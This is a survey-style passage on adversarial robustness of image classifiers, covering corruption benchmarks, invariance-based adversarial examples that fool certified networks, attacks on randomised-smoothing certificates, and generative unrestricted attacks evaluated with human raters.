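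The page also lists results for a two-class version of MNIST, on which a small network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues classified every clean digit correctly but none of those an attacker had rotated and shifted. An unrestricted contest on photographs did run later, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes it.

### Defended networks on corrupted digits

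Researchers can test how a defended network handles unfamiliar digits without using an attacker. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples made by small changes to an image and errors on noisy images are two forms of the same problem. If so, a defence that reduces one should reduce the other. They recommended testing defences on corrupted images.

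Mu and Gilmer (2019) made such a test for handwritten digits, called *MNIST-C*. They chose 15 corruptions from 31 candidates and applied them to the MNIST test set, at severities that caused networks to make more errors but left the digits readable by eye. The table compares an ordinary network with Mądry and colleagues' network and with ABS, the classifier that Schott and colleagues built from generative models.

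| Corruption | Ordinary network (per cent correct) | Mądry and colleagues | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22 | 98.40 | 98.99 |
| Raised brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 98.08 |
| Scattered specks | 95.20 | 57.47 | 97.10 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 65.21 | 52.14 |
| Inverted vertical stripe | 91.47 | 62.54 | 24.39 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 56.33 | 53.75 | 50.24 |
| Outlines only | 67.17 | 79.76 | 62.81 |
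| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 90.68 | 78.84 | 81.36 |

The adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one, probably because of the threshold filters that protect it so well at ε = 0.3. Raising the brightness can push the blank background past a threshold, so that the filters respond to all of it. The specks expose the same weakness that Schott and colleagues found by changing a few pixels completely. The adversarially trained network did clearly better only on outlines, which lose the solid strokes.

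Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network had a different design from the defended one, which could account for some of the gap. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) avoided this problem by comparing each defended network with an ordinary one of the same design. It still found severe drops for adversarial training and no significant gain in robustness.

On MNIST, these results count against Ford and colleagues' expectation, but they don't in general. Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where simple thresholds don't work. The damage on MNIST seems to come from a solution that suits nearly black-and-white images and small L∞ changes.

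Training on more kinds of corruption did not solve the problem either. When Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 per cent. Training on all 31 raised it to 98.0 per cent.

Adversarial training still transfers poorly, even to a different attack strength ε. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained for one ε degrade substantially at another, and proposes a single network that takes ε as an input.

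The gap is wider between different kinds of attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD, which slightly changes every pixel of a program rendered as an image, with MalGuise, which alters a few parts of the program without changing its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD gave no consistent protection from MalGuise. On this evidence, robustness is "not a property of the model alone, but of the model-threat ...".

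## 2019 to 2025: certificates that hold while the answer is wrong

A certificate guarantees that a network gives the same answer throughout a ball around an image, but that answer can still be wrong. A small change within the ball can turn a 3 into a 5 while the network still classifies it as a 3. An attacker can also search outside the ball for an image that the network misclassifies so consistently that the wrong answer gets its own certificate. Researchers demonstrated both kinds of attack in 2019 and 2020.

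### Answers that should have changed

PGD looks for changes that alter a network's answer without altering what people see. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked instead for visible changes that leave the answer the same. They built a classifier whose layers can all be run backwards. It outputs as many numbers as the image has pixels, but only ten of them, the digit scores, affect the answer. They combined the ten scores from one digit with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second digit but had exactly the same scores as the first. The same method worked on ImageNet photographs, with all 1,000 scores unchanged.

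An image like this is called an invariance-based adversarial example because its true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blamed the usual training loss, which does not train a network to use every feature of a digit once a few of them predict the label.

With no limit on the size of the change, these images are the same as the unrestricted adversarial examples of Song and colleagues. Suppose a network reads a new 3 as an 8. Compared with another 3, the answer has changed and the label has not. Compared with an 8, the label has changed and the answer has not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore added a limit. Let x be an image that the classifier f labels correctly, and let o be the label people give. Then x\* is an invariance-based adversarial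 example within ε if people read it as some digit and

f(x\*) = f(x), o(x\*) ≠ o(x), ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε

If x has a certificate at ε, the first condition holds for every image in the ball. The attacker can then ignore the network and only needs to find a change within ε that makes people see a different digit.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image. No change to an image can alter its answer, so it is perfectly robust by the usual definition but useless. The paper's more realistic example is a network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. If someone adds strokes of value 0.45 to an image of the digit 1, people may read it as a 4, but the strokes round to 0 and the network classifies the same rounded image as before.

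### Why no simple distance matches people's labels

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance measure. They call a distance aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. L∞ is far from aligned. Shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel can give a distance of nearly 1, while adding faint strokes that turn it into an 8 might take only 0.4.

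With a misaligned distance, no choice of ε avoids both kinds of error. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into another digit. If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), a network trained to give the same answer for all changes up to size ε may still misclassify images with larger changes that do not alter the digit. If ε is larger than ε\*(x), a network that gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius ε around x must misclassify at least one image in it. The value of ε\*(x) varies from image to image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to attack than others.

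Tramèr and colleagues proved that replacing the distance with an aligned one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. An aligned distance would always give the right label for a new image if it were used to find the nearest of ten labelled images, one of each digit. If the new image is a 3, for example, the labelled 3 must be the nearest, because alignment means that every 3 is closer to the new image than any other digit is. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if the distance between two images is defined as 0 when they have the same label and 1 when they don't.

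The lemma rules out only alignment, a very strong condition that requires every 3 to be closer to every other 3 than to any 8. A certificate needs only that no other digit lies within ε of the image, which L∞ can satisfy if ε is small enough. How small ε must be on MNIST depends on what people see, so Tramèr and colleagues tested it.

### Changing the digit within the limit

Their automated attack under L∞ goes as follows.

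1. Take a test image, for example a 1.
2. Take the training images of digits that are easy to reach from it. For a 1, these are the 4s and 7s.
3. Rotate each of them by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20 per cent and resize it by up to 50 per cent. These changes should leave its label alone.
4. Pick the transformed image that is closest to the test image.
5. Move every pixel of the test image towards that target by at most ε.

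Step 5 shows why the attack is difficult. At ε = 0.4, a blank pixel can rise only to 0.4 and an inked pixel can fall only to 0.6, so the strokes being erased stay darker than the ones being added. The attack works best when the two digits already share most of their strokes, which is why the alignment in steps 3 and 4 matters.

Under L0, the attacker can change a pixel completely but tries to change as few pixels as possible. After the alignment, the attack marks every pixel that differs from the target by more than 0.5 and groups the marked pixels into clusters. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, may require only the cluster that closes the loops on the left. The attack tries every combination of clusters and uses an AC-GAN, the kind of generator that Song and colleagues used, to score how much each result looks like the new digit. This halved the number of changed pixels, to a median of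 25.

Neither version uses the classifier under attack. Labels from people are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of images and tested every classifier on it. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand, in a program that enforced the limit on each pixel.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

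| Attack | Images on which people changed the label (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| L0, automated | 55 |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21 |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37 |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88 |

At ε = 0.4, a person with an image editor could turn nearly nine in ten digits into other digits. The automated attack succeeded on fewer than half as many, so its figures greatly understate how many digits can be changed within that limit.

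### A certified network that people disagree with

Tramèr and colleagues gave these images to a network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP for *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). That paper reports certified errors of 12.06 to 12.74 per cent at ε = 0.4, depending on the training settings, while PGD caused errors of 9.47 to 10.39 per cent. The network therefore classified about 87 per cent of the test images correctly with a certificate, and by the usual measure a stronger attack could cause few further errors.

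The certificates held, and the network gave the original label to 96 per cent of the 100 automatically generated images at ε = 0.4. But its labels matched people's labels on only 60 or 63 per cent of them (the paper gives both figures). On the images edited by hand, the match was 12 per cent, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve.

A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these figures. People changed the label on 37 per cent of the automated images and 88 per cent of the edited ones, so such a network would agree with them on 63 and 12 per cent. The low agreement therefore comes from the certificate, and any other network with certificates for the same images would do just as badly.

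The 12 per cent is also easier to interpret than the success rates of Song and colleagues, which were based only on images that had already fooled the network. The edited images were made from 50 random test digits, and none was dropped for failing to fool it. If robustness means agreeing with people on every image in the ball, the network's accuracy at ε = 0.4 is at most about 12 per cent, with a sampling error of roughly nine points either way.

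The same reasoning applies at ε = 0.3, the usual test on MNIST. People editing images by hand could turn 26 per cent of digits into other digits within that distance. A classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer for those edits, so it could have certificates for at most 74 per cent of the test images. The best certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 is 94.00 per cent. At least 20 points of that must come from images that have another digit within that distance, though so few images were edited that this figure could be off by about 12 points. Raising certified accuracy above roughly 74 per cent would therefore make networks disagree with people more often.

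### Defended and undefended networks

For the other classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues counted only the automated attacks that had changed the label people gave the image, and measured how often each classifier gave the new label.

| Classifier | L0 (per cent) | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Defence against L0 changes | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
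| Binary ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarial training, L2 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |

The undefended network did best in every column, although PGD reduces its accuracy to zero at ε = 0.3. The two classifiers with the best L∞ results under ordinary attacks, binary ABS and the network adversarially trained for L∞, never gave the new label at ε = 0.3. Binary ABS missed it because rounding removes almost every change of that size.

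Small differences in the table mean little. The middle column is based on about 21 images, so the gap between 33 and 19 per cent is three images. Even the undefended network still gave the old answer for two-thirds of them, so excessive invariance also comes partly from ordinary training.

The percentages also need some care because they cover only images whose label had changed. Tramèr and colleagues contrast the 8 per cent for binary ABS at ε = 0.4 with its 60 per cent accuracy under ordinary attacks at that distance. The 60 per cent, however, is a share of all attacked test images.

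A more controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design with PGD at values of ε from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often as ε rose. A network trained at ε = 0.2 had almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, where its accuracy was only 6 per cent, yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance-based examples of that size. Choosing a small ε therefore doesn't fully avoid the problem.

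### Why test accuracy hides the problem

A network can ignore changes large enough to alter a digit and still classify the test set well, because few such altered digits appear in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and nearly black and white, and the closest two training images of different digits are 0.737 apart. The training set has no faint or half-erased strokes, so training never penalises a network for ignoring them.

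Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which two features matter here. The feature x₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The feature x₂ is +1 or −1, and might match the label 50.5 per cent of the time in the world at large but 99 per cent of the time in a tidied dataset. A classifier that looks only at x₂ is then 99 per cent accurate on the tidied dataset, and no L∞ change of up to 0.99 can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, so an attacker can make every answer wrong while all the certificates still hold.

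A possible MNIST counterpart of x₂ is the number of pixels darker than mid-grey. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset, and changes of 0.4 barely affect it, but people don't recognise an 8 by how many dark pixels it has.

Training could break such accidental links by varying the features that should not matter, which Tramèr and colleagues tried with data augmentation. For each training image, they drew ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD from each, and trained on the worst result. At high ε, the network cannot do this task perfectly because some attacked images really do show another digit, and accuracy under attack fell as ε grew. A poor score at ε = 0.4 is therefore a useful sign that the limit is too large.

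The augmented networks agreed with people more often than the plain adversarially trained ones, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended network. A more obvious remedy is to train directly on invariance-based examples with their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested this with images from the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, adding them both after and during ordinary adversarial training. It found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness that depended on the training procedure.

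Photographs have the same problem in principle. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture took an L2 change of 19, no larger than random noise that leaves the bird clearly visible. The problem matters less in practice because photograph classifiers resist only much smaller changes.

### Certificates from random noise

An attacker can also get a certified wrong answer by moving far from the original image. This work mainly targeted randomised smoothing, which can certify networks too large for the methods of Raghunathan and colleagues or Wong and Kolter. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

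Let p₁ be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no L2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 1.16. With 0.80 and 0.20, it is 0.42.

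The proof is short for two classes. Moving the image by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. Among all classifiers that give the leading answer with probability p₁ before the move, the one whose probability drops the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). The leading answer stays the same as long as this exceeds one half, which means ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

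The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the network can be any size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at an L2 distance of 0.5. Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from samples, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

The formula doesn't use the true label. If the classifier labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a swan "hook", the image gets the same radius of 1.16 as it would if the classifier had labelled those copies "swan".

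### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, set out to produce images that are certified for the wrong class. If an attacked image has a certificate of radius R for a wrong class, the classifier assigns that class to every image within L2 distance R of it. The classifier labels the original image correctly, so the original must be more than R away. The attacker therefore needs a change that is large in L2 distance but hard to notice.

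Their Shadow Attack drops the limit on distance and penalises visible features of the change instead. For an image x and a wrong class t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

L is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer t with a strong certificate. C limits the average change in each colour, so the picture doesn't become much brighter or redder overall. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, and keeping it low prevents speckled noise. D keeps the changes to red, green and blue similar, so the attack lightens or darkens areas without tinting them, and the result resembles soft shadows. A smooth change of 0.05 to every value in a small CIFAR-10 photograph has an L2 size of about 2.8, several times the certified radii.

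Against randomised smoothing, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. The attack therefore pushes the copies as a group into the wrong class, and the certified radius grows as more of them are misclassified. On CIFAR-10 Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong class and kept the best result, but on ImageNet they had the computing power to try only ten of the 1,000 classes. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, or for 98.5 per cent of them when δ had to be purely grey.

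| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that the attacked images had larger radii on average, which is true of CIFAR-10 but not of ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. At those levels, a defender could treat a small radius as a sign of attack, but an unreliable one, because radii vary widely among both attacked and unmodified images. Trying more than ten target classes might also have narrowed the gap between the averages. A later study, *Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates*, reports imperceptibly altered ImageNet images with larger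 certified radii than those for the original class.

The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10, whose L∞ certificates don't rely on noise. On average, the larger networks at ε = 8/255 gave certified right answers for 28.8 per cent of natural images and certified wrong answers for 32.7 per cent of attacked images. All of these wrong answers would have passed the check Wong and Kolter had suggested, which was to treat every image without a certificate as suspicious.

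Ghiasi and colleagues did not test MNIST, but a generated digit could also carry a certificate for the wrong label. If a network classifies a generated 3 as an 8, and gives the same answer for every image within 0.1, the wrong answer has a valid certificate at ε = 0.1. Song and colleagues' search kept any digit that the network misclassified, whether or not it had a certificate. An attacker who wanted certificates could replace the first term of the search's loss with one that also rewards a wide margin, as the Shadow Attack does.

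These certificates are all true. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports false certificates obtained through a programming error in one certifier, which approved any image whose scores were all equal, at any ε. Gradient descent could find such images for MNIST networks, and because their scores were tied, the slightest change could have altered the answer. Correcting the code removes those false certificates but would not stop the Shadow Attack.

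### Certificates as a guide for attackers

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) used certificates to find smaller adversarial perturbations. Because an attacker gains nothing by searching within the certified radius around an image, each step of the attack jumps just beyond it, in the direction that narrows the gap between the top two classes.

Certificates help the attacker again once the classifier gives a wrong answer. Suppose the misread image is 2.6 from the original and has a certificate of radius 0.4. The attacker can move the image almost 0.4 straight back towards the original, and the answer is guaranteed to stay wrong. Repeating this with the certificate at each new point shrinks the change further.

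On MNIST networks with randomised smoothing at σ = 1.0, this attack found the smallest change of five methods for 97 per cent of the images on which it succeeded. Its median change was 2.23, compared with 2.62 for PGD. At σ = 0.5 the medians were 2.02 for the attack and 2.17 for PGD, and the attack took 0.34 seconds per image compared with PGD's 2.04. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but this much larger gap may overstate the attack's advantage. Each median covers only successes, and PGD succeeded on 82 per cent of images compared with the attack's 63, so PGD's median includes more of the difficult images.

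Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators publish only the predicted class and keep both the certificates and the class probabilities secret, since anyone who has the probabilities and knows σ can calculate the radius. Secrecy would not stop attackers with white-box access, the usual assumption on MNIST, because they can compute the certificates themselves.

### Certificates and security

The larger dispute is over how people will interpret a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified defences may provide "more security theater than actual security". Researchers often describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This description assumes that the image being certified is clean and correctly classified. If an attacker has already altered the image, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer may restore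 the correct label.

From this they conclude that a user cannot tell from a certificate alone whether someone has attacked an image. They regard only the absence of a certificate as a reliable basis for action. This is a serious limitation for systems in use, because incoming images have no recorded true labels.

They also point out that an attacker can switch to another distance metric. An L2 certificate of 1.4 on MNIST covers L∞ changes only up to 0.05.

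Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that users were misled, and they call for studies of how people understand these claims.

Critics of certification agree with its defenders that the certificates remain true. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof behind the CROWN-IBP network "mathematically correct", and Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates they exploited "technically correct". The original papers were also careful about what they claimed. Cohen and colleagues define certified robustness as a guarantee that the prediction is constant around an image, and Wong and Kolter had warned that a certified prediction on a new image could be wrong.

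This reply works well against the Shadow Attack, because certified accuracy counts test images with known labels, and large changes to those images do not make the count wrong. It is much less convincing against invariance-based examples. A certified accuracy of 87 per cent at ε = 0.4 suggests that the network is right throughout the balls of that radius around the images it counts, but people who looked at images from inside those balls said the network was usually wrong.

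## 2019 to 2026: newer generators, labels checked by people, and defences trained on generated images

Song and colleagues had to run a new search for each adversarial digit. From 2019, researchers trained generators that produce such digits directly, and extended the attack to photographs. Much of this later work relies on the generator to keep the label correct. In 2025, people rated altered photographs from six attacks, three that used diffusion models and three that changed colours, as clearly less realistic than the originals. Each defence built with a generator covers only what that generator can produce.

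### AT-GAN: errors without a search

Wang and colleagues built AT-GAN in two stages. They first trained an ordinary generator G₀, much like the one Song and colleagues used. They then made a copy, G, and trained it against the target network f to minimise the average, over random codes z, of

α · H(f(G(z, y)), t) + β · ‖G₀(z, y) + ρ − G(z, y)‖₂

H is a loss that falls as f gives more probability to the wrong digit t. The other term keeps each new image near the one that G₀ generates from the same code, plus a little random noise ρ. α and β weight the two terms. With a very large β, the method resembles an attack that makes small changes to generated digits.

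After this training, one pass through G should turn any code into an adversarial digit, with no further access to the target. Making 1,000 digits took 0.2 seconds, not counting the training, while the 2018 search needed at least two and a half minutes. Dunn and colleagues had also retrained a generator to fool a network, but they kept training it as a GAN, so it still had to produce realistic images. AT-GAN's second stage has no critic and relies on closeness to G₀ to keep its images realistic.

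The table gives success rates on the four MNIST designs on which Wang and colleagues had also run the 2018 search.

| Design | 2018 search, PGD-trained network (per cent) | AT-GAN, ordinary network | AT-GAN, PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.6 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| B | 80.7 | 99.5 | 95.6 |
| C | 87.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| D | 44.5 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

PGD training lowered AT-GAN's success rate by at most 9.3 percentage points. AT-GAN needs no restarts, so its success rate presumably counts every code, including those that fail. But here too, Wang and colleagues reported no human labels.

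The AT-GAN paper offers a theorem to show that its generated digits follow almost the same distribution as real ones, and concludes that they are just as realistic. The paper's own results rule this out. The PGD-trained network of design A misread 0.9 per cent of real digits, so it should misread about 0.9 per cent of any digits from the same distribution, but it misread 91.4 per cent of AT-GAN's. The proof wrongly assumes that two images that are close together must be about equally probable.

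The errors were also fairly specific to the network under attack. Digits that AT-GAN made to attack an ordinary network of design A fooled an ordinary network of design C 65.3 per cent of the time, but a PGD-trained one only 17.2 per cent. That PGD-trained network misread 90.0 per cent of the digits made to attack it.

### Checks on generated digits

People labelled the generated digits in Khoshpasand Foumani's (2020) thesis, *On the Evaluation of Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks*. Khoshpasand Foumani trained ten generators, one for each digit, using only images of that digit. The attack searched the generators' input codes for digits that fooled an ordinary network, then kept those that also fooled the target. The only information it needed from the target was the predicted digit.

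Three people labelled 1,000 images for each target, and an image counted as a success if their majority vote differed from the target's answer. The success rate was 85.7 per cent for an adversarially trained network and 73.8 per cent for binary ABS, the classifier that Schott and colleagues built from generative models. These rates again cover only images that had already fooled the target. They aren't directly comparable with the 2018 figures, which used a stricter rule that required people to see the requested digit. The lower rate for binary ABS would be consistent with it making fewer mistakes of its own, because the generators' malformed digits would then make up more of the images collected.

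Khoshpasand Foumani also argued that the 2018 attack overlooks many adversarial digits, because an AC-GAN favours images that its auxiliary classifier can easily classify. As evidence, the thesis reports that 71 per cent of the new attack's images transferred from one undefended network to another, compared with 4.9 per cent for the 2018 attack. This comparison is weak because the 71 per cent comes from 100 images that were all meant to be 6s, apparently before anyone had removed the malformed ones. Song and colleagues had removed malformed images from their set, and had built it against a defended network.

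The 2018 experiment did not measure accuracy on generated digits before any search. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) measured this for five small networks of their own in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*. The networks classified 97.7 to 98.5 per cent of unsearched digits as the digit the generator was asked to draw, nearly matching their accuracy on real digits. Without a search, generated digits were therefore not much harder to classify than real ones, and the generators probably drew the wrong digit no more than about 2 per cent of the time.

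An attacker then ran PGD on each latent code instead of the pixels, and could change the code by a root-mean-square amount of 0.3 per entry. In one setting, accuracy fell to between 38 and 46 per cent. This accuracy is a share of all starting codes, so it measures robustness better than a share of successful attacks does.

Training on noisy images nearly doubled the L2 change a network could withstand, but its accuracy under the latent attack was 44.0 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for an ordinary network. With only 600 images, that difference could easily be due to chance. Buzhinsky and colleagues did report a correlation between the two kinds of robustness on MNIST, but they found no correlation or a negative one on photographs of faces and scenes.

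Nobody labelled these attacked digits either. On MNIST, the successful attacks made large changes that moved the codes into regions where the generator had not been trained, so some of the "errors" may come from images that no longer show the requested digit.

### From digits to photographs

Better generators made the same approach possible on larger images. Poursaeed and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used StyleGAN, which has two kinds of input besides the original code. Style inputs control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and noise inputs control fine detail. The attack repeats a step much like FGSM on either kind. For the styles s, with the noise n held fixed, the step is

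sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − 0.004 · sign(∇ₛ J(F(g(sₜ, n)), k))

Here g is the generator, F is the classifier, J is its loss and k is the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. On scenes, the attack needed an average of 3.7 steps when it changed the noise and 6.8 when it changed the styles. It sets no limit on the distance in pixels, but it stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

Three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked photographs, and 99.2 per cent of the majority votes matched the intended class, compared with 85 to 89 per cent for digits in 2018. Digits change class more easily because a slight bend in a stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, whereas a few small steps rarely turn a bedroom into a church.

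Poursaeed and colleagues also used 800 of the images to test a certified ImageNet classifier based on randomised smoothing. Its accuracy was 63.1 per cent on clean images, 37.8 per cent on those with altered noise and 21.7 per cent on those with altered styles. They had built the images to fool a different, undefended network, so attacking the certified classifier directly might have lowered its accuracy further. The certificates remained valid because the attacked images lay far outside the certified distance.

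Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs in attacks on photographs. They generate images by removing noise step by step, and this process can be run backwards to find the noise that would regenerate a given photograph. An attacker can then adjust that noise, much as Song and colleagues adjusted a latent code.

A slight adjustment to the noise may produce a quite different picture. To prevent this, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, first trained a small set of extra weights on the one photograph until the model reproduced it even from disturbed noise. Their attack, APA, then takes ten steps of 0.04 and keeps every entry of the noise within 0.4 of its starting value. It also steers the denoising towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

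They tested APA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made the adversarial images to fool one undefended network, a vision transformer, then tested them on others. Undefended networks misclassified an average of 74.8 per cent. Three adversarially trained networks did hardly better, misclassifying 71.4 to 73.6 per cent. These three had trained on adversarial images made against other networks, a method that Tramèr and colleagues introduced. An adversarially trained vision transformer misclassified only 42.1 per cent, so adversarial training can give some protection against these attacks. These rates include photographs that the networks would have misclassified without an attack, 8.4 per cent in this transformer's case.

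Jiang and colleagues used automatic measures and examples to assess the quality of their images. They did not report asking people what the images showed.

### A definition that people can test

Without a limit on distance, only people can confirm that an attack has left the label alone. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a definition and a procedure for testing attacks with human raters. Take a photograph x that has exactly one correct label, which the network f gets right. Let x′ be an altered version, made by a method that is not defined by a limit on pixel distance. Write P(y | x) for the share of people who would give x the label y, and R(x) for a person's rating of how unmodified x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

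argmax P(y | x′) = argmax P(y | x)

f(x′) ≠ argmax P(y | x′)

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

In words, people's most common label stays the same, the network gives a different one, and altered images look about as real on average as images from the original source. Because realism is judged against that source, an old, blurred picture may stay blurred.

The conditions on x rule out two kinds of false success. Without them, an attacker could submit an unchanged image that the network already misclassifies, or make the network switch from one valid label to the other on a picture that shows both a dog and a ball.

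This definition deliberately excludes images made from scratch, including the digits of Song and colleagues, because they have no original x. A similar rule for these images could require the network to correctly classify the image generated from the starting code before the search begins. The 2018 search had no such rule, so some of its successes may have been ordinary mistakes that needed no attack.

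Requiring an image to look unmodified is also stricter than the 2018 definition, which requires only that people and the network disagree about the label. The stricter requirement suits an attacker who has to get past someone looking for signs of tampering. It is unnecessary for a spammer, or for anyone who only needs people to read a crooked 3 as a 3.

### What 346 raters saw

Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, using 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly. They recruited raters online and paid a base rate of £9 an hour. Raters first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Each then scored 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers used six further images as attention checks and excluded raters who failed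 two. Of 599 people invited, 346 gave usable answers: 74 for one attack, 61 for each of two others, and 50 for each of the remaining three.

Fazlija and colleagues required evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable, because when it finds no difference, the images may look alike or there may be too few ratings to detect a difference. If the measured gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, the limit is three standard errors away and the attack passes. If the standard error is 0.2, the attack fails, because the true gap could easily exceed the limit.

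| Attack | Method | Success against the network (per cent) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours with a colouring model | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours each region | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
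| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the limit. NCF fooled the network most often but was the easiest for people to spot, while AdvPP looked the most real and succeeded on only 8.1 per cent of photographs. Newer methods were not always better, since SemAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack.

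The choice of network probably made the images look worse. An attacker has to make larger changes to fool a network trained against small ones, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest this is one reason the recolouring was more obvious than in the samples originally published with the attacks. If so, adversarial training also has some value against unrestricted attacks, because it makes them easier for people to notice.

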